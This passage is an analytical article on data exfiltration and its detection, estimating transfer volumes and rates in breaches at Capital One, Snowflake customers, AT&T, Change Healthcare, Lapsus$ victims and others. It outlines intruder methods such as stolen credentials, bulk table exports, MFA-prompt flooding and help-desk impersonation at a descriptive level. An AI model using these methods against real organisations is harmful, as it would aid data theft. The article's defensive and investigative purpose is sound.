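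An alarm on total traffic would almost certainly have missed the theft even if the thieves had sent all 37 GB in one day, because that is less than a thousandth of the 40 TB that the hypothetical site in the first section sends in a day. An alarm on a single machine might have caught it, depending on how the thieves spaced their downloads. The hypothetical server usually sends 5 GB a day and has an alarm set at 8 GB, so five 600 MB segments in one day would reach the threshold. At a steady 1.5 GB a day, the same theft would usually stay below it.

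None of the official accounts mentions whether Equifax had an alarm based on the number of bytes leaving the company. The GAO wrote only that the thieves removed large amounts of personal data "without triggering an alarm". Such an alarm could have kept working after the certificate expired.

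## Capital One, Snowflake and other thefts from cloud platforms

The Equifax thieves had to bring their files out through the company's own network, where a meter could have counted the bytes. When a company rents storage from a cloud provider, its files sit in the provider's data centres, and anyone with a valid login may be able to download them from anywhere. Stolen data then travels directly from the provider to the thief, so a meter on the customer's own internet connection would not record the transfer.

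Cloud providers also build their links for bulk transfer. At 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours, and the thief's own connection is more likely to limit the speed than the provider's. At the hypothetical site in the first section, a terabyte was 2.5% of a day's outbound traffic. A large provider serves thousands of customers, so nobody could find a terabyte in its total outbound traffic.

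Providers measure each customer's outbound traffic because they usually charge for it, but a customer is unlikely to notice a theft from the bill. At 9 cents per gigabyte, a stolen terabyte adds $90 to an invoice that may run to millions of dollars, and the invoice arrives after the data has gone. The customer is more likely to detect the theft in the provider's logs of who opened which file or ran which query, provided that someone has turned the logs on and reads them.

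### Capital One, 2019

Capital One, an American bank, kept credit card applications in storage rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). In March 2019, Paige Thompson, an engineer who had worked for AWS in 2015 and 2016, copied many of them. *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), by the FBI agent in charge of the case, describes the theft command by command. A jury convicted Thompson in 2022.

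Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, which let commands from outside reach one of its servers and run there. Programs on a cloud server often need to read files in storage, so the provider gives the server credentials for an account that can read them. Thompson's first command obtained these credentials. Her second used them to list more than 700 storage folders, and her third copied the contents of every folder the account could read.

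Thompson no longer needed the server after the first command. She ran some of the copying commands from an address belonging to a company that hides its users' locations, so the files went from Amazon's storage to her, bypassing the faulty firewall. A meter on the server would probably have recorded little more than the credentials, a few kilobytes at most.

Capital One's logs contained much better evidence. On 12 March someone using an IP address belonging to the same company tried to reach the bank's data. On 22 March someone used the account to list the storage folders several times and copy files, sending the list commands through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The folders were listed again on 21 April. According to the bank, this account did not normally list folders. An alarm triggered by any use of that command would have caught Thompson however little data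 she took.

Nobody acted on these entries for almost four months. On 17 July a stranger emailed Capital One's address for reporting security flaws, warning that some of its data seemed to have leaked onto GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The page held Thompson's three commands and her list of folders, and its web address included her full name. Capital One tested the commands and found that they still worked 117 days after the copying. Thompson had also posted a list of files in an online chat in June, and the theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer if she had been more discreet.

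Martini put the number of stolen applications at "likely tens of millions". Morris (2019) reported in *New Indictment Alleges Capital One Hacker Also Hit a University, State Agency* that the theft affected more than 106 million customers and applicants. Under the assumptions used above for Equifax (100 to 1,000 bytes a person, compressed to a quarter of that size), this comes to between 2.7 and 27 GB. Sending 27 GB in a single day takes an average of 2.5 Mbit/s.

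Capital One could probably have worked out roughly how much data went out by adding up the sizes of the files read on 22 March. It had records of reads of individual files, because it told the FBI that the account had opened one of the stolen files only once between January and July. AWS could also have counted the bytes, but it had no obvious way of knowing that an intruder was using this customer's account.

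Prosecutors later alleged that Thompson had built a scanner to find other customers' servers with similar faults, and Morris reports that the indictment covered more than 30 other organisations. She also allegedly used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining takes a lot of computing power, so customers might have noticed it on their bills sooner than the copying.

### Snowflake, 2024

Snowflake runs large databases for other companies. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to log in to its customers' accounts and downloaded "terabytes" of data from at least ten organisations, according to a Department of Justice indictment of two men that October. One of them, Connor Moucka, pleaded guilty in August 2026 and faces sentencing on 27 October. The other, John Binns, was still outside American custody in early August. A former US soldier, Cameron Wagenius, received 70 months in prison for his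 part in the thefts (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*).

Most of the passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect the logins saved on an infected computer. These were often personal computers, according to an executive at Mandiant, which investigated the thefts (TechTarget's *Mandiant*, 2024). At least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had credentials that were already exposed. Criminals had held some of the passwords since November 2020, and the owners had never changed them. The accounts did not require a second factor, and the customers had not restricted logins to trusted locations.

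The number of Snowflake customers breached is not certain. Mandiant and Snowflake originally notified about 165 organisations that they were potentially exposed. The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026) points out that prosecutors now give 165 as the number of customers whose accounts the thieves got into, and that their announcement also says "over 150". The later figure may rest on better evidence, but some caution is warranted because it matches the earlier number of notifications.

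### How the thieves exported tables

A whole table can be taken out of Snowflake with a few standard commands. One creates a "stage", a storage area for files, another copies the table into it, normally as compressed files, and a third downloads them. Everything before the download happens on servers outside the customer's network, so the customer gets none of the usual warnings that data is being gathered for theft on its own machines.

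A guide by Mandiant (2024) helped customers search their logs for these commands. In one investigation, the thieves explored the databases with DBeaver, an ordinary database browser, ran more precise queries with a Java program, and made the large downloads with Snowflake's own command-line tool. They checked that the stolen account had permission to read a table before choosing it.

Snowflake customers could search a year of queries by default, a much longer record than many earlier victims had. The thieves' queries left clear traces in it. Hijacked accounts suddenly read many more distinct tables than usual, and in one case the thieves ran several thousand duplicate queries on three separate days. Mandiant recommended comparing each account's daily count with its own average, much as Marchetti and colleagues did for machines.

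The main source of false alarms was again backups and other routine jobs, which used the same commands as the thieves did. Mandiant's investigators had to filter these out by hand, even though they already knew a theft had taken place and often had some of the thieves' IP addresses.

Counting bytes worked much less well. Snowflake's records include a field for the bytes that each query sent over the network, but after discussing it with Snowflake, Mandiant concluded that this figure and similar ones were "not entirely accurate" and should not be used to tell a client how much data it had lost. An alarm set on that field would therefore have been unreliable. A customer could still estimate the loss from the sizes of the tables in the logged queries.

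### AT&T and Ticketmaster

Thieves took records of the calls and texts of nearly all mobile customers of AT&T, the American telephone company. Krebs on Security (2024) put the number of customers at roughly 110 million and noted that AT&T had protected the database with only a username and password. The records covered May to October 2022 and one day in January 2023, and did not include the content of calls or messages.

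According to AT&T's regulatory filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the thieves copied files from 14 to 25 April 2024. AT&T learned on 19 April that someone claimed to have copied its call logs, and it started its incident response immediately, but the thieves continued copying files for another six days.

Prosecutors were more precise about an unnamed victim, a major American telecommunications company. The description and dates match AT&T, and Moucka has since admitted stealing AT&T's records, according to Krebs on Security's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026). The thieves took about 50 billion records from the company on at least three days, 14, 15 and 24 April, the last of which was five days after AT&T heard of the theft.

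AT&T has not claimed that it watched the intruder deliberately, as officials at OPM had. It may not have stopped the thief sooner because it could not tell from the thief's boast which account had been stolen, or even which system the data came from. A company as large as AT&T may keep call records in several places. If AT&T had checked its Snowflake query logs on 19 April, it could probably have seen the exports of 14 and 15 April and blocked the account before the third.

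The number of records allows a rough estimate of the volume. AT&T's filing describes records that link two telephone numbers and give the number of contacts and the total length of calls over a day or month. Two ten-digit numbers take up 20 bytes as text, so a plausible record is 40 to 100 bytes. The estimate is then

50 × 10⁹ records × 40 to 100 bytes = 2 to 5 TB

before compression, or 0.5 to 1.25 TB if compression reduced the files to a quarter of their size. Over three full days, that is 15 to 39 Mbit/s. If these assumptions are about right, thieves took something like a terabyte from one company in a few days, and the company learned of it from the thieves' own claim.

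Ticketmaster's figure is more famous but has weaker support. In late May 2024 a criminal group called ShinyHunters offered a database of 560 million Ticketmaster customers for $500,000 and claimed it was 1.3 TB. The Record's *Live Nation confirms Ticketmaster breach after hackers hawk stolen info* reports that journalists and researchers confirmed that at least some of the data was genuine, but this does not establish the total. The claimed size is plausible, since it works out to about 2.3 kilobytes per customer, enough for contact details and some past orders.

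Ticketmaster's *Notice of Data Breach* dates the unauthorised activity from 2 April to 18 May. Its parent company, Live Nation, identified the activity on 20 May, according to its *Form 8-K* (2024), a week before the data went on sale. The filing does not explain what led to the discovery. Live Nation may have noticed unusual logins or queries, or an outsider may have warned it, so there is no good reason to assume that anyone saw the data leaving.

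The thieves may have finished copying long before 18 May. The Record reported that the newest entries in one sample of the data came from March 2024. This fits a copy made in early April better than one made in mid-May, though a single sample is weak evidence.

The table compares these two thefts with one from a retailer that prosecutors did not name. In June, the thieves moved more than 10 GB of the retailer's data to a computer in Washington State, so they had stolen at least that much.

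| Victim | Volume | Kind of figure | Period used | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 0.5 to 1.25 TB | Estimated from 50 billion records | Three days in April | 15 to 39 Mbit/s |
| Ticketmaster | 1.3 TB | Claimed | 2 April to 18 May | 2.6 Mbit/s |
| Unnamed retailer | More than 10 GB | Stated, partial | 14 April to 24 May | More than 0.02 Mbit/s |

The rates for Ticketmaster and the retailer are minimums, since they are averaged over the whole period of access. If the thieves took 1.3 TB from Ticketmaster in one day, the rate was 120 Mbit/s. This traffic would have crossed the victims' own internet connections only if the thieves had chosen to route it through them.

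Mandiant discovered the wider campaign through the market in stolen data. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Mandiant received intelligence in April about stolen database records, which investigators later traced to one organisation's Snowflake account. Mandiant found other victims in May and notified Snowflake. Snowflake said it became aware of the activity on 23 May, 39 days after the earliest access in Mandiant's timeline.

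### Salesforce and Drift, 2025

In 2025 thieves used similar methods against companies that used Salesforce's software to keep track of their customers. In one campaign, callers posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve a program that could export records in bulk. The program was often a modified copy of Salesforce's own export tool. The employee's approval gave it valid access, so the thieves did not need to break in.

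Many companies had connected their Salesforce accounts to Drift, Salesloft's chat program for company websites. These connections used tokens, digital keys that let one program log in to another without a person typing a password. In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export data from hundreds of companies over about ten days. They did not need to telephone anyone, and a second factor at login would not have stopped them because no person was logging in.

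The thieves searched the exported text for passwords and keys to other cloud services. Passwords and keys are tiny, but they can give access to much larger stores of data.

Salesforce was best placed to count the outgoing bytes in both campaigns, since the data left from its servers. Its customers could look for unusual export jobs if they had the relevant logs. The thieves were using Salesloft's keys, but Salesloft could not have seen the exports in its own traffic because the records did not pass through its network.

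### The provider's view and the customer's

Snowflake said that no vulnerability, misconfiguration or malicious activity within its products had caused the thefts. Mandiant traced every incident it worked on to stolen customer credentials and found no evidence that the thieves had started by breaching Snowflake's own corporate systems. Mandiant's findings call for some caution because Snowflake had hired it, but Moucka's guilty plea describes the same method. AWS had a similar defence in 2019. CRN's *10 Things To Know About The Ex-AWS Worker* (2019) cites sources who said that Thompson had exploited Capital One's misconfigured application rather than the underlying infrastructure.

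Two details slightly complicate Snowflake's account. The company acknowledged that a thief had used a former employee's credentials to enter demonstration accounts, which it said held no sensitive data. Prosecutors also alleged that Moucka and Binns had accessed the provider's own "protected computer networks" between 17 April and 24 May 2024. That wording is broader than Snowflake's statement but compatible with it, because it may refer to the demonstration accounts or to customers' accounts on servers the provider controlled.

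Critics mainly objected to Snowflake's defaults. Customers could protect their accounts with a second factor, but Snowflake let them store the records of a hundred million people behind a password alone. None of the victims had a second factor in place, but this is weaker evidence against Snowflake than it seems, because the thieves were looking for accounts without one. A better argument is that Snowflake could have protected every customer with one change instead of relying on each customer to turn on the protection.

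Snowflake's later changes suggest that it accepted at least part of this argument. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reports that in June 2024 Snowflake was developing a plan to require a second factor. It began to require one by default for people using accounts created from October 2024. According to the Hacker News, the final phase was scheduled for August to October 2026, more than two years after the thefts, and stops the remaining customers from logging in with only a password. Trial accounts are exempt. After the Capital One theft, AWS also introduced a version of its credential service, in November 2019, that is harder to reach through a misconfigured firewall, though customers could keep using the old one.

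The provider can also see patterns that no single customer can. An AT&T analyst checking the logs might have seen one account behaving oddly, while Snowflake could have compared accounts and might have noticed the same unfamiliar tool or group of addresses exporting tables from dozens of unrelated companies. The thieves used a custom tool, which Mandiant calls Frostbite, and according to prosecutors they ran searches with it at several victims on the same day, 17 April.

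A provider can warn a customer about an unusual export without reading the data or automatically blocking the transfer. Blocking is risky because the provider usually doesn't know which exports a customer has authorised, and stopping a nightly backup by mistake could do real damage. Customers may also not want the provider to examine their queries closely. If Snowflake had told AT&T on 14 April that an account was exporting billions of records to an unfamiliar address, AT&T could have checked with the account's owner before the next day's copying.

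## Ransomware groups that steal before they encrypt

AT&T learned that its call records had been stolen because someone boasted about them. Ransomware groups normally tell their victims themselves, because they want to be paid. They make a company's files unreadable by encrypting them, then offer to sell the key. In double extortion, they copy the files before encrypting them and also demand money for not publishing the copies.

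The second demand still puts pressure on victims with good backups, because restoring the files does nothing about the stolen copies. About 41% of victims could restore their systems without paying, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which draws on cases investigated by the security company's Unit 42 team. Victims who pay can't check that the group has deleted the copies.

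Coveware, a company that helps ransomware victims respond, wrote in *Mass Data Exfiltration Campaigns Lose Their Edge in Q4 2025* that criminals increasingly combined encryption with the threat of exposing stolen data in 2020 and 2021. It said the threat of exposure worked well at the time partly because victims weren't confident they could work out what had been taken. A company that had counted its outgoing bytes would at least have known whether the thieves had 10 GB or 10 TB. Poor monitoring therefore helps thieves during both the theft and the negotiation.

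Not every ransomware attack includes a theft. Palo Alto Networks found encryption in 78% of its extortion cases in 2025 and data theft in 57%, so at least 35% involved both. *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report by the security company Sophos, gives a similar figure, with theft confirmed in 49.77% of ransomware cases and either confirmed or possible in 53.92%. The true share may be higher, because missing firewall logs often left Sophos' investigators unsure whether data had been stolen.

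### Why the thieves hurry and then announce the theft

An espionage group like APT1 benefits from staying hidden for years. A ransomware group only has to stay hidden until it encrypts the files, and each extra day gives the victim another chance to find it. This makes a high transfer rate much less risky for the ransomware group. If sending data at 100 Mbit/s sets off an alarm that an analyst reads two days later, a spy would lose access that might have lasted years, but a ransomware group may already have finished.

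The group announces the theft because a threat to publish files works only if the victim believes the group has them. It usually leaves a ransom note, and may send samples or name the victim on a public "leak site", where groups sometimes exaggerate how much they stole. In nearly half of the ransomware cases in which Sophos confirmed a theft, the data appeared publicly within 19.5 days. The public may never hear about the other victims, especially those that paid.

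Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, learned it had been attacked from a ransom note found in its control room on 7 May 2021. The company shut down the pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The group responsible, DarkSide, had copied data before encrypting the company's office systems. Press accounts of how much data it took and how fast relied on unnamed sources, so the transfer rate is not reliably known.

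### The usual course of an attack

Published incident reports describe a similar sequence in many attacks. The intruders get in, often with a stolen password, and look for the servers where employees keep shared files. They copy what they want out of the network and then encrypt the originals. One group may break in and another carry out the theft and encryption. Kutscher reports that the median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off to the second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This interval reflects how closely the groups cooperate and doesn't measure how soon data leaves the network.

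The intruders mostly use ordinary tools. Sophos found that the archiving program they misused most was WinRAR, which millions of people use to compress files. It also found that they typically tried to reach Active Directory, the system that controls logins on most companies' Windows networks, within 3.4 hours.

Many groups then copy the files to commercial cloud storage with ordinary synchronisation software. A search for malware will miss the transfer. If the company already uses the same storage provider, the main clue in its flow records will be the volume of data sent.

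Ransomware groups clearly prefer to encrypt files when few people are at work, but the evidence that they time data theft the same way is weak. Sophos found that intruders launched 88.1% of ransomware and carried out 78.85% of data thefts outside business hours. The hours outside 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday make up about 70% of the week, so thefts at random times would produce nearly the same result for theft. Copying data at night also leaves thieves less legitimate traffic to hide behind, which seems to have helped expose the first intruder at OPM.

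### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. The chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, described the attack to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024). On 12 February 2024, criminals used a stolen login to enter a portal that gives employees remote access to their desktops and did not require a second form of authentication. They moved through the network and copied data, then encrypted Change's systems on the morning of 21 February. The company immediately cut the connections to its data centres, but the intruders had already copied the data.

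Change Healthcare says the thieves copied the data out between 17 and 20 February, so they began about five days after they got in and finished the day before the encryption. The company learned of the attack from the ransomware and did not confirm the theft until 7 March, 15 days after the encryption. By the test used for the other cases, it did not notice the data leaving.

Later lawsuits describe a slightly longer intrusion. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Announces Lawsuit against Change Healthcare* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 11 February. The Nebraska Attorney General alleges that someone posted a customer support employee's username and password in a Telegram chat group that day. Witty's date may be that of the first login. Both states say nobody detected the intruder until the ransomware attack.

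Nebraska also alleges that the hacker took "terabytes" of data. A state court allowed its lawsuit to proceed in November 2025, but that ruling, *Order Overruling MTD* (2025), restates the allegations and does not establish that they are true. If "terabytes" means at least 2 TB, and the transfer filled all four days, the average rate was

8 × 2 × 10¹² bits ÷ 345,600 seconds ≈ 46 Mbit/s

or more than twenty times the rate of APT1's largest theft. If the transfer began late on 17 February and ended early on 20 February, it lasted little more than two days, and the rate was close to 93 Mbit/s.

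Even the lower rate comes to 500 GB a day. If all of it left from a single machine, that would have been more than ten times what the busiest machine uploaded on the network Marchetti and colleagues studied. It could have been much harder to see in the company's total traffic, because a claims clearing house sends data to thousands of outside organisations. At the hypothetical site in the first section, an extra 500 GB would raise the day's total by an eighth of a standard deviation.

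Witty testified that UnitedHealth repels an attempted intrusion every 70 seconds, or more than 450,000 a year. Monitoring the data that leaves its network is a separate task, and this figure doesn't measure how well the company did it.

The encryption also made the loss harder to measure. Witty said that identifying the people affected would take months, partly because the attack had compromised the files containing their data. On 13 March, three weeks after the attack, the company obtained a set of the stolen files that was safe to examine. UnitedHealth paid the ransom before Witty testified, and he said the decision was his.

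### The 1.4 TB theft announced in 2026

On 18 November 2026, Ukrainian prosecutors announced that they and the FBI had exposed a ransomware group of at least 27 people. At least 28 companies had paid the group more than $40.5 million. Police carried out 66 searches, and four suspects are in custody, according to UNN's *Ukraine and the FBI expose a hacker network extorting over $40 million*. They have not yet stood trial.

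Members of the group phoned employees, posed as IT support, and persuaded them to hand over passwords or install remote-access software, the acting head of Ukraine's National Police, Maksym Tsutskiridze, said in an interview quoted in Help Net Security's *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million* (2026). One member kept the employee talking while another broke into the network, and they ended the call only after confirming that they had access.

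The group took 1.4 TB from one American company. It demanded $10 million and received $5 million, then spread the attack to other companies in the same corporate group. The officials did not name the company or explain how they arrived at the volume, so 1.4 TB is a stated figure. They also gave no dates for the transfer, so the table shows the average transfer rate for several possible durations.

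| Length of the transfer | Average rate | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 130 Mbit/s | 1.4 TB |
| Four days | 32 Mbit/s | 350 GB |
| Thirty days | 4.3 Mbit/s | 47 GB |

Ransomware groups usually work quickly, so the first two lengths are more plausible than the third. But even a thirty-day transfer from one machine would have equalled the uploads of the busiest machine Marchetti and colleagues observed. Nothing in the officials' account suggests that anyone noticed the transfer.

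This theft was probably not typical. Obozrevatel's *Викрали 1,4 терабайта даних і вимагали мільйони доларів*, a Ukrainian news report based on the prosecutors' statement, describes it as one of the largest documented cases. The $5 million payment was more than three times the average for the 28 companies. Officials announcing arrests have a reason to choose an impressive example, and the other victims may have lost much less data.

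### How soon after entry the data leaves

Three companies that investigate break-ins published statistics in 2026. All three sell protection against the attacks they describe, and their samples include only organisations that became their clients.

Palo Alto Networks measured the time from the first break-in to confirmed data theft, using more than 750 major incidents in over 50 countries. The median was two days. The fastest quarter of intrusions took no more than 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. These figures cover all kinds of intrusion, not only ransomware.

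Palo Alto Networks advertised the change as attacks becoming four times faster. Its summary, the *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), describes 72 minutes as the time needed in "the fastest cases", which is wrong, since 22% of intrusions took less than an hour, up from 19% the year before. The boundary of the fastest quarter could fall from 285 minutes to 72 with so small a rise in that share only if the distribution was very uneven. In 2024, about 6% of intrusions took between 60 and 285 minutes, so a shift of a few percentage points was enough to move the boundary that far. If all 750 cases had usable times, three percentage points would be about 22 cases.

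Very fast thefts have therefore become somewhat more common, but the figures do not show that intruders in general have become four times faster. There is also some doubt about the sample, because KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), a copy of the press release, gives the period as October 2024 to September 2025, while the comparison of speeds uses calendar years.

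Sophos studied 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, again covering all types of attack. Attackers typically took data 78.83 hours, or a little over three days, after the attack began. Organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees made up 84% of Sophos's cases, while Unit 42 worked with large organisations. But the two companies may have defined the start of an attack differently, so the gap between Unit 42's two days and Sophos's three is not good evidence that large organisations lose their data sooner.

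The companies disagree about what made the attacks so fast. Palo Alto Networks attributes much of the speed to criminals' use of AI, and had simulated an AI-assisted attack that reached data theft in 25 minutes. The simulation shows that such speed is possible, but it is not evidence that criminals used AI in the cases the company counted. Sophos found only one case in its caseload where an attacker had undeniably used generative AI, to make a fake video that the employee who received it reported before it did any harm. However, investigators mostly cannot see attackers' own computers, so neither company could directly observe how often criminals used AI.

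Their commercial interests also differ slightly. Palo Alto Networks recommends automated response, AI-based detection and a standing contract with an incident-response team, all of which look more urgent if thieves need only 72 minutes. Sophos sells round-the-clock monitoring and reports a median dwell time of two days for its monitoring customers, compared with five for organisations that called in its emergency team. Monitoring probably explains part of this difference, but organisations are also more likely to call for emergency help when an attack has already gone badly.

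The third company, Mandiant, measured the hand-off between criminal groups and how victims first learned of an attack. Mandiant says its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, a figure that can't be compared directly with the other two companies' case counts. Mandiant sells incident response, and its advice includes expanding network monitoring and testing defences with simulated attacks.

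These times don't measure how long a large theft takes once it has begun. Copying a terabyte at 100 Mbit/s takes about 22 hours. A thief who reaches the files 72 minutes after breaking in may still need most of a day to copy them all, so defenders have much more time to stop a theft of terabytes than one of a few gigabytes.

### Noticing the theft before the ransom note

In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Outsiders warned another 15%, and 41% found evidence themselves. Fewer than 56% of the victims can have seen data leaving before the attackers told them, since finding malware or encrypted files also counts as evidence. As with the APT1 cases, Mandiant's sample probably makes victims look somewhat less alert than they are.

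Sophos found that data left only 1.87 hours before someone detected the attack, but this is weak evidence that defenders are noticing outgoing data. A ransomware group often encrypts files soon after copying them, and the encryption then reveals the attack. At Change Healthcare, too, the victim's first sign of trouble came shortly after the theft ended. The figure could be encouraging if the 1.87 hours began when the transfer did. A thief would then have had to send about 1.2 gigabits per second to take a terabyte before detection, and many larger thefts would still have been in progress.

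Defenders sometimes stop ransomware groups from encrypting systems, but only after the groups have taken data. Sophos classed 12.71% of its cases, or about 84, as data theft rather than ransomware, and some of these were attacks of this kind. Stopping the encryption may still have spared the victims serious disruption.

Named examples of a victim cutting off a ransomware group's transfer partway through are hard to find. This may be because victims have little to gain from publicizing a theft they stopped, and because records are missing. Sophos found that some firewalls kept logs for only seven days by default, and some for 24 hours, so a victim that disconnected its network in time might still be unable to show how much data the thieves had already sent.

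Where logs did survive, Palo Alto Networks often found evidence of the attack in them afterwards. The victim's staff had missed it because it was scattered across several unconnected systems, and they would have had to piece it together during the attack. Palo Alto Networks' investigators needed at least two sources of evidence in 87% of cases, and as many as ten in complex ones.

Encryption may soon alert fewer victims to thefts. Its share of Palo Alto Networks' extortion cases fell from 92% in 2024 to 78% in 2025, as more criminals relied on the stolen data alone. Palo Alto Networks says that skipping encryption is faster and quieter and avoids the signs that defenders used to look for. A company whose computers still work may learn of the theft only when the extortion demand arrives, or not at all if the thieves prefer to sell the data quietly. Sophos's investigators often saw intruders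 enter a network, copy data and leave without identifying themselves or trying to contact the victim.

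## Lapsus$ and the theft of source code

Lapsus$, a group that attacked large technology companies in 2021 and 2022, sometimes boasted about a theft while the download was still running, whereas ransomware groups usually wait until they have finished copying. It often took source code, the text programmers write to create software. It demanded money but rarely followed up.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, published the fullest official account, *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). It describes a loose group based mainly in Britain and Brazil, with eight to ten known members in April 2022, several of them teenagers. An executive whose company had dealt with the group told KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that companies had not prepared for attackers like Lapsus$, who wanted whatever they could get from two or three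 accounts in the next six hours rather than the long-term access that spies seek.

### Getting in through employees

The group had several ways of getting the employee login it needed. According to Microsoft (2022), the group bought passwords and session tokens on criminal markets. A session token keeps someone logged in to a service, so a thief who copies one may not need the password or the second factor. The group also looked for employees to bribe. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) reported that a leading member had offered staff at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon up to $20,000 a week.

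If an account required a second factor, the group could send repeated prompts to the employee's phone, hoping the employee would eventually approve one. Members also phoned help desks to get passwords reset, posing as employees and answering security questions such as the first street the employee had lived on. This failed at Iqor, a customer-support company, where staff repeatedly refused to change the security settings on stolen accounts and the group gave up after many days.

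Once inside, members typically connected their own computer to the victim's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link for remote employees, and downloaded files through it. They connected through relays near the victim to make the login location look plausible. Unlike the transfers in the Snowflake thefts, these could appear in the victim's own traffic records, but so would ordinary downloads by developers working from home.

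### Nvidia and Samsung

Nvidia, the chip maker, discovered the intrusion on 23 February 2022, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022). Lapsus$ first claimed the theft the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms company data was stolen in cyberattack last week* (2022). KrebsOnSecurity's article on the group's leaked private chats (2022) dates the break-in to 26 February, which is too late if the other two dates are right. Nvidia therefore seems to have found the intruders before they claimed the theft. It did not tell the press how it found them, so the early discovery is not evidence that anyone saw data leaving.

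Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 1 TB from Nvidia. Data Center Dynamics put the first published batch at 19 GB, and the Cyber Safety Review Board put the total released at about 150 GB, or 15% of the claim. The group had a reason to hold files back, because it was threatening to release more unless Nvidia met demands that included removing a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. The full terabyte is possible, but only the published part has independent support. Nvidia confirmed that it lost employee credentials and proprietary information, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, but did not say how much.

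Some of the most useful files were tiny. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach* lists more than 70,000 employee email addresses and scrambled passwords. Other hackers later unscrambled many of the passwords. At 100 bytes for each address and password together, the list would take up about 7 MB. The group also released two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign its software. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, according to NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2022), but criminals still used them to make malware look as if it came from Nvidia.

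Lapsus$ also claimed that Nvidia had retaliated by encrypting the stolen files on the thieves' machine. To join Nvidia's VPN, the thieves had to enrol the machine in the software Nvidia used to manage employees' computers, and they said Nvidia reached it through this connection. They also said they had a backup. Nvidia declined to comment to KrebsOnSecurity. If the story is true, Nvidia located at least one copy of its data, but only after the thieves had made another.

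The theft from Samsung is less well documented. By 4 March, Lapsus$ had published about 190 GB of Samsung's data, including source code, and Samsung confirmed the theft on 7 March. According to LevelBlue, a security company, Samsung reported that the stolen data included no personal information about customers or employees. These accounts give no date for the break-in or for Samsung's discovery of it, so Samsung may have learned of the theft from the leak.

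None of the three main victims published a transfer window. The table uses the executive's six hours as a hypothetical one.

| Victim | Volume | Kind of figure | When the company noticed | Average rate over six hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1 TB | Claimed | 23 February, a day before the group's claim | 370 Mbit/s |
| Nvidia | About 150 GB | Published | As above | 56 Mbit/s |
| Samsung | About 190 GB | Published | Unknown | 70 Mbit/s |
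| Microsoft | About 37 GB | Published | Before the group's announcement | 14 Mbit/s |

The published volumes would have fitted into six hours on an ordinary business connection. Nvidia's full terabyte would have needed a fast one.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also lists some much larger thefts by Lapsus$ and similar groups, but its list mixes victims' disclosures with press reports and attackers' claims. One entry is a theft of more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) from a telecommunications company. Sending that much data would take 93 days at a constant 10 gigabits per second, so the figure, if it is real at all, is probably the amount the attackers could access rather than the amount they took.

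Another entry lists 50 TB that attackers "stole and deleted" from a government agency. KrebsOnSecurity identifies the victim as Brazil's health ministry and mentions only the deletion. Deleting 50 TB takes a few commands and almost no bandwidth, but sending it out within a week would take about 660 Mbit/s.

### Microsoft's interrupted download

Over the weekend of 19 and 20 March 2022, the group posted and then deleted screenshots suggesting that it had accessed the code for Microsoft's Bing search engine and Cortana voice assistant, according to iTnews' *'Single account' compromise led to Microsoft's Lapsus$ code leak*. On 22 March it released about 37 GB of code from more than 250 projects. It claimed to have 90% of Bing's code, according to ImmuniWeb's *Microsoft, Okta Share Details on Recent Lapsus$ Cyberattacks* (2022).

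Microsoft published its own report the same day. The thieves had taken over a single account with limited access, and Microsoft's security staff were already investigating it "based on threat intelligence" when the group went public. Microsoft wrote that the announcement "escalated our action", and its team intervened while the theft was in progress.

One of the thieves admitted on Telegram that Microsoft had cut the download short. A company might invent an interruption to look competent, but the thieves had no reason to support a false claim. The leaked chats also show that the group was copying the repositories, the folders that hold each project's code, in alphabetical order. The published code came from the start of the list, including Azure, Bing and Cortana.

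Microsoft did not explain what the threat intelligence was. The term usually means information about attackers, such as addresses they have used before or stolen logins they have offered for sale, rather than an alarm about outgoing data, which Microsoft does not mention. Its investigators had not yet blocked the account when the group boasted. Microsoft therefore stepped in when it did mostly because of the boast, and a quieter thief might well have finished. At 100 Mbit/s, the 37 GB would have taken only 49 minutes to copy.

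The earlier investigation probably still helped, because Microsoft knew from it which account to block. AT&T may not have known this when it heard about the theft of its call records. Microsoft is one of the few victims in these cases known to have stopped a transfer partway through, but there is no sign that it detected the transfer from the traffic.

### T-Mobile and the count of repositories

The leaked chats describe a theft that is a better test of monitoring. In March 2022 the group's leader told the other members that he had access to T-Mobile's source code. About 12 hours later he posted a screenshot of a script and said it had downloaded more than 30,000 repositories. If the download took the full 12 hours, it averaged about 42 repositories a minute.

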